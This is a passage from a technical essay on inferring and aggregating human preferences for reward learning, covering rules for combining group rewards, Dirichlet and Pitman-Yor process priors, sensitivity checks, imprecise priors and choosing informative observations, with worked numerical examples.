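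| Reward for group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Lowest reward in any group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda count | 49.9% | 50.2% | 49.9% |

The average favours a short or long summary, while the other two rules favour a medium one. A developer who fits a single reward to pooled comparisons gets the Borda ranking without having chosen it. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe training losses in general as implicit rules for aggregating preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that methods designed for diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

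Shirali and colleagues argue for averaging rewards across groups. Comparisons determine each group's reward only up to an added constant, so a rule for combining rewards should give the same ranking whatever the constants are. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums do this. Suppose responses A and B have rewards of 3 and 1 for one group, and 0 and 1 for another. A rule that picks the response with the higher minimum reward selects B. Adding 10 to both of the second group's rewards leaves its comparisons unchanged, but the rule now selects A. The average is higher for A in both cases.

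Chakraborty and colleagues use this kind of max-min rule to protect the worst-off group. The rule needs a convention for setting the zero point of each group's reward, such as measuring gains from a common starting policy, because comparisons alone do not determine it.

The average is therefore a reasonable objective when one policy has to serve everyone, each person should count equally, and the developers have enough information about annotators to estimate it. The average also depends on measuring everyone's rewards on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry model sets β = 1 for everybody, so if one group answers twice as consistently as another for the same strength of feeling, its inferred rewards are twice as large and it gets twice the influence. Shirali and colleagues treat the choice of rule for combining preferences as a social and policy question, since a policymaker may want to give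 more weight to disadvantaged people.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) treats the two problems separately. It first estimates each annotator's weights on a fixed set of base rewards. The resulting personal reward models then form a jury that votes on candidate responses under a rule the developers choose openly. Voting on rankings avoids the need for a common scale but ignores how strongly each person feels. In tests with simulated annotators from different centuries, both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change which response won.

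## Ways to expose and loosen the assumptions

An analyst can identify many of a prior's assumptions before seeing any data, and can weaken some of them. Each technique has a drawback and leaves other assumptions in place.

### Simulating behaviour from the prior

The easiest way to check the prior is to draw reward functions from it, compute the policy each one implies, and see whether those policies are plausible. An analyst can often judge this even without knowing whether a reward of 0.4 is plausible.

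Suppose someone who has finished dinner can go to bed or stay up, and those who stay up then read, watch a film or wash up. The analyst gives the four outcomes independent rewards, each uniform between −1 and 1, and no reward to staying up itself. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so 75 per cent of simulated people stay up. If the analyst splits "watch a film" into a comedy and a thriller, 80 per cent do. The prior is flat over rewards, but it predicts that most people will choose the action that leads to more entries on the analyst's list.

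Lazzati and Metelli designed their prior to avoid this kind of bias. It gives all six deterministic policies in this example the same probability, so half the simulated people stay up, however many films there are. But the result depends on how the analyst lists the actions. If going to bed by the stairs and going to bed by the lift are listed as separate actions, the share who stay up falls to a third.

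The model of behaviour matters too. As *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* explains, a reward function and a prior on β together give a prior over policies. Take a single choice between washing up and leaving, again with independent uniform rewards. With β = 1, no simulated person picks either option more than 88 per cent of the time, and three quarters pick washing up between 27 and 73 per cent of the time. With β = 10, 59 per cent pick one option at least 99 per cent of the time. An analyst who knows a household where someone nearly always washes up can reject the prior with β = 1 without fitting a model.

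Simulation requires solving one planning problem per draw, and 1,000 draws estimate any share with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. It can't distinguish between rewards that produce the same behaviour. In the earlier example with options A and B, prior means of 0 and 5 give identical simulated choices. Adding the third option, with its known reward of 3, separates the two priors, because that option is the best of the three in 99.7 per cent of draws under the first prior and 0.05 per cent under the second. The analyst should therefore also simulate the environment in which someone will use the inferred reward.

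The same check is useful after fitting. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports Choi and Kim's finding that the posterior mean reward can imply a policy inconsistent with the demonstrations. For example, if the posterior gives an 80 per cent probability that A is better by 1 and a 20 per cent probability that B is better by 10, the mean reward favours B by 1.2, even if the person chose A.

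### Refitting with other settings

Once there are data, an analyst can refit the model with several values of α, several base measures and several kernels, and report which conclusions change. Some conclusions are more sensitive to these choices than others. The table uses the earlier example of the sixteenth person, who has a reading of 3 when the other fifteen people have θ = 0 and G0 has a standard deviation of 3.

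| α | Probability of a new type | Estimated θ of the dissenter | Average θ of all sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 55% | 1.48 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 86% | 2.32 | 0.14 |

Someone who reports only the average could fairly say that α hardly matters here, but someone who has to serve the dissenter could not.

Refitting a Gaussian process with different length scales shows where its estimates depend mainly on the kernel rather than the data. In the sink example, the analyst knew that the reward at a fill level of 0.2 was 2. The expected reward at 0.5 is 0.02 with a length scale of 0.1, 1.21 with 0.3 and 1.91 with 1, while the reward at 0.2 stays at 2 in all three fits.

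Refitting a large model many times is slow, and it is unclear which alternatives to try. Giordano, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics*, fit the model once with variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. They then use a derivative to predict how the fitted parameters η would change:

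η(α) ≈ η(α₀) + (dη/dα at α₀) × (α − α₀)

The approximation works best for small changes in α. If the fitted parameter for the dissenter is the log-odds of a new type, increasing α from 1 to 1.5 gives an approximate probability of 67 per cent for a new type, close to the exact 64 per cent. Increasing α from 1 to 5 gives 99 per cent instead of the exact 86 per cent.

Giordano and colleagues also question the Beta distribution used to break the stick, which they find hard to justify except by convenience. They multiply its density by exp(tφ(v)), where v is the fraction broken off, φ is any bounded function and t is the size of the change. They then use the derivative with respect to t to find the change within a given band that would affect a conclusion most. No such band includes a change in α, because the ratio of two Beta densities with different α is unbounded, so an analyst needs to check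 α separately. Giordano, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics (Rejoinder)*, discuss extending the approach to other priors and conclusions.

Stable results across refits suggest only that the results don't depend much on the settings that varied. If no feature records whether a housemate is asleep, refitting with a different α or kernel will lead to the same mistake about washing up.

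### Priors on the settings

An analyst can give a setting a prior and let the data inform it, instead of comparing several values. With a prior on α, the inferred number of types can converge to the true number, but only under strict conditions.

Estimating the discount σ of a Pitman-Yor process is of limited help. *Empirical and Full Bayes estimation of the type of a Pitman-Yor process* (Franssen and van der Vaart, 2022) shows that if some people have exactly the same values, and the share of the k-th largest type is proportional to 1/k^a, the estimate converges to 1/a. This limit is 0.5 for a = 2 and 0.67 for a = 1.5. The precision depends on how many types have a share of at least 1/n, where n is the number of people. With 10,000 people and a = 2, only 77 types do.

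The estimate therefore describes how quickly the sizes of types fall off, but it cures neither the Pitman-Yor inconsistency nor the bias.

Estimating α alongside σ works worse still. Franssen and van der Vaart show that the maximum likelihood estimate of α depends on fine details of the type sizes and can fall at either end of the range the analyst allows. They suggest it may be better not to estimate α.

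The base measure can also be learned if the data come in labelled groups, such as towns. A hierarchical Dirichlet process draws each town's population from a Dirichlet process with a shared base measure G0, and draws G0 from another Dirichlet process with concentration parameter κ and base measure H. Because G0 is discrete, different towns can share exactly the same types.

Suppose κ = 1, H is the standard normal distribution, and everyone observed in nine towns has θ = 2. If each town counts as one draw from G0, the expected G0 puts nine tenths of its weight on 2 and one tenth on H. The first person from a tenth town then has a 5 per cent probability of having a negative θ. If the analyst had fixed G0 as the standard normal and modelled the towns separately, that probability would still be 50 per cent.

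This moves the assumption up a level to H, because any type that has not appeared in an earlier town still comes from H. The data contain only one draw from H for each distinct type. The method also requires group labels, which anonymous comparisons lack. Franssen and van der Vaart note that existing work on hierarchical versions of the Pitman-Yor process aims to discover structure in the data rather than to correct the posterior's centre.

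### Letting the base measure be anything

In the example about staying up, the prediction changed when the analyst split one film into two. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) rules this out with what it calls the embedding principle, under which the probability of an event should not depend on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. The paper combines this with a symmetry principle, under which an ignorant person favours no outcome. Peter Walley proved that the only model that satisfies both principles gives every event a range of probabilities from 0 to 1, which requires a set of priors rather than a single prior.

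Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecise Dirichlet process with application to the hypothesis test*, apply this idea to the Dirichlet process. They fix α and let G0 range over all distributions. If k of n people have a value in region A, the expected share of the population in A is (k + αG0(A))/(n + α). G0(A) can be anything from 0 to 1, so the expected share lies in the interval

(k/(n + α), (k + α)/(n + α))

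Before any data, the interval is (0, 1). After n people are observed, its width is α/(n + α). The table gives the interval for the share of people with negative θ, assuming that 15 per cent of those observed have a negative θ and that each person's θ is known exactly.

| People observed | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.3–19.0% | 12.0–32.0% | 7.5–57.5% |
| 200 | 14.9–15.4% | 14.6–17.1% | 13.6–22.7% |
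| 2,000 | 15.0–15.0% | 15.0–15.2% | 14.9–15.8% |

The interval shows only how much the answer depends on G0 and leaves out sampling error. With twenty people and α = 1, the posterior standard deviation of the share is 7 or 8 percentage points at either end of the interval, which is more than the interval's width.

Unlike a Dirichlet process with α close to zero, this set of priors doesn't rule out values of θ that nobody has shown yet. If none of the twenty people has θ above 3, the expected share above 3 lies between 0 and 4.8 per cent when α = 1. The interval for the average θ is infinite unless the analyst limits θ, because a base measure can put its probability on arbitrarily large values. If the twenty people average 2 and the analyst limits θ to between −10 and 10, the interval is 1.4 to 2.4.

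The analyst still has to choose α. A larger α always gives a wider interval, which contains the interval from any smaller α. Benavoli and colleagues recommend the value at which the first observation halves the interval's width. That value is 1 for a single share and 0.41 for their own application, which compares two groups.

In that application, the method reports that one group tends to have higher values only if that conclusion is probable enough under every base measure. If the base measures disagree, it returns "indeterminate". Benavoli and colleagues compared it with the standard rank-sum test and with a Dirichlet process whose α goes to zero. When their method was indeterminate, the other two still gave definite answers, but these were little better than random guesses. With 20 observations, such cases could make up almost 20 per cent of the total.

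An analyst who knows something about G0 can use a smaller set. Ruggeri (2010), in *Nonparametric Bayesian robustness*, studies several such sets, including one for analysts who know how two quantities are distributed separately but not how they are related. In another, G0 is a mixture of a chosen distribution, with weight 1 − ε, and any other distribution, with weight ε. If the chosen distribution is the standard normal, ε = 0.1, α = 5, and three of twenty people have a negative θ, the interval is 21 to 23 per cent, compared with 12 to 32 per cent for the full set. Ruggeri also found that the Hellinger distance between the resulting Dirichlet processes can reach its maximum for any positive ε, so the distance between two priors is a poor guide to how much their conclusions differ.

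### Whether such wide sets leave a usable answer

Finite data always fit many explanations, so any learning method needs an inductive bias, a preference for some explanations over others. The objection to wide sets of priors is that a set wide enough to remove this bias would also prevent the method from reaching a conclusion.

An interval of 14.3 to 19.0 per cent is a usable answer, so the objection doesn't defeat the imprecise Dirichlet process when values are known exactly. But the method still has an inductive bias, because it fixes α. If α could be any positive number, the interval would be 0 to 100 per cent whatever the data.

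The objection is much stronger when the analyst sees only behaviour. Piatti and colleagues prove that if every observation has positive probability under every possible population, data cannot narrow the range of any quantity whose range was completely open beforehand. Their example is a medical test with known error rates. If those rates are positive, however small, no number of test results narrows the interval for the share of people who are ill. Boltzmann choices also have positive probability under every reward function, and normal readings have positive density under every θ. So in the example of the twenty people, the interval from the observed readings is 0 to 100 per cent.

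For example, suppose some people prefer washing up by one unit of Q and the rest prefer leaving by one unit. With β = 1, the first group washes up 73 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent. An analyst sees one choice by each of twenty people, and fifteen wash up. These choices are about 22,000 times more probable if everyone prefers washing up than if nobody does. But the set contains base measures that assign a probability of one in a million, or one in a trillion, to a preference for washing up, and twenty choices are too few to outweigh them. The table shows the interval for the expected share who prefer washing up, with α = 1, when the analyst excludes base measures that give either preference less than some minimum probability.

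| Minimum probability | Expected share who prefer washing up |
|---|---|
| 1% | 78–99.7% |
| 0.01% | 33–100% |
| 0.0001% | 0.6–100% |
| None | 0–100% |

Piatti and colleagues suggest this kind of restriction, and report preliminary experiments in which it made learning possible. They see its main problem as justifying where to draw the line, and in this example the usefulness of the answer depends on where it is drawn. The objection is therefore right that the analyst has to add an assumption, but the assumption can be weak, and it is explicit, so a critic can dispute it. Excluding only base measures that give one preference a probability of at least 99 per cent is enough to conclude that most people prefer washing up. More observed choices would make the exact minimum matter less, because they would outweigh all but the most extreme of the remaining base measures.

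Many practitioners avoid the problem by treating noisy observations as exact. Piatti and colleagues say this is hard to justify in theory but acknowledge that it has given useful results. They do not resolve the conflict.

Worst-case planning over reward functions has the same difficulty. Lazzati and Metelli explain that one can choose the policy whose worst loss across all rewards compatible with the behaviour is smallest. Since those rewards are unbounded, every policy's worst loss is infinite until the analyst restricts the rewards, for example to between −1 and 1. The bias this restriction introduces is unclear, and the resulting problem is generally hard to solve computationally.

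### Other priors over populations

An analyst who needs the number of types can put a prior on it directly by using a mixture of finite mixtures, which also gives the types' shares a Dirichlet distribution and draws each type's reward from G0. Chaumeny and colleagues used a geometric prior with a mean of 10 for the number of types and made all combinations of shares equally probable.

This makes small types less probable under the prior. If 1,000 people fall into exactly two types, the smaller has ten members or fewer with probability 2 per cent, compared with 39 per cent under a Dirichlet process. Spurious small types are therefore less likely to appear, and the inferred number of types converges to the true number if the model of behaviour is right. But it takes stronger evidence to recognise a real small type, such as a lone dissenter.

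If the model of behaviour is wrong, a mixture of finite mixtures can give a wrong number of types with more confidence than a Dirichlet process mixture. When Chaumeny and colleagues tested both with a model that ignored correlations, the mixture of finite mixtures usually concentrated its probability on one number, which varied from one data set to the next, while the Dirichlet process mixture spread its probability more widely. Overall, they found that the two priors often gave very similar results in practice.

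These priors still depend on G0. Chaumeny and colleagues used a geometric distribution, which is the earlier case with η = 0.9. If an analyst applies that prior directly to exact values that never repeat, G0 keeps about half the weight. Chaumeny and colleagues avoided this by using a mixture model.

The Pitman-Yor process better suits populations with a long tail of small types, but its intervals can miss the true value. Franssen and van der Vaart correct the intervals by subtracting the known bias, (σK/n) × (G0 − U), from both ends. The table shows how often 95 per cent intervals contained the true share in their simulations, with and without the correction.

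| Observations | Shares ∝ 1/k², uncorrected | Corrected | Shares ∝ 1/k^1.5, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.7% | 81.4% | 55.9% | 88.4% |
| 100 | 77.2% | 94.1% | 23.1% | 95.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.5% | 97.1% | 0% | 98.5% |

The correction takes almost no computation. But it centres the interval on the observed frequencies, so in large samples the prior has little influence on the estimate, and the result is no longer a posterior interval. The guarantee covers only discrete populations whose values the analyst observes exactly, which excludes rewards inferred from noisy behaviour.

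### Choosing what to observe

The remaining option is to keep the prior and collect data on the parts of the reward that it would otherwise determine. Observing the same person in sufficiently different environments can identify their reward up to a constant, and a well-chosen question can sometimes identify the constant as well.

Suppose the two analysts with prior means of 0 and 5 offer the person a choice between A and the third option, with β = 1, instead of watching choices between A and B. The first analyst puts the probability that the person picks A at 14 per cent, and the second puts it at 94 per cent. If the person picks A, this single noisy choice favours the second analyst's prior by about seven to one.

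A program can search for such questions if the analyst lists the candidate reward functions. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) does this within the framework of Ramachandran and Amir, over a set that contains no redundant candidates. The analyst can drop one of two redundant candidates and add its prior probability to the other's. This simplifies the search, but the search will then miss any question that would separate the two in a different environment. An analyst who cares about new environments has to consider them when deciding which candidates are redundant.

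Better questions take people's time, and some would be dangerous to answer by observing behaviour. For example, an analyst should not let a household mix bleach with an ammonia cleaner, which produces toxic gas, to learn how much its members would dislike the result. The analyst can ask them to compare descriptions of outcomes instead, but this requires a model of how people answer hypothetical questions, which is a new assumption about behaviour.
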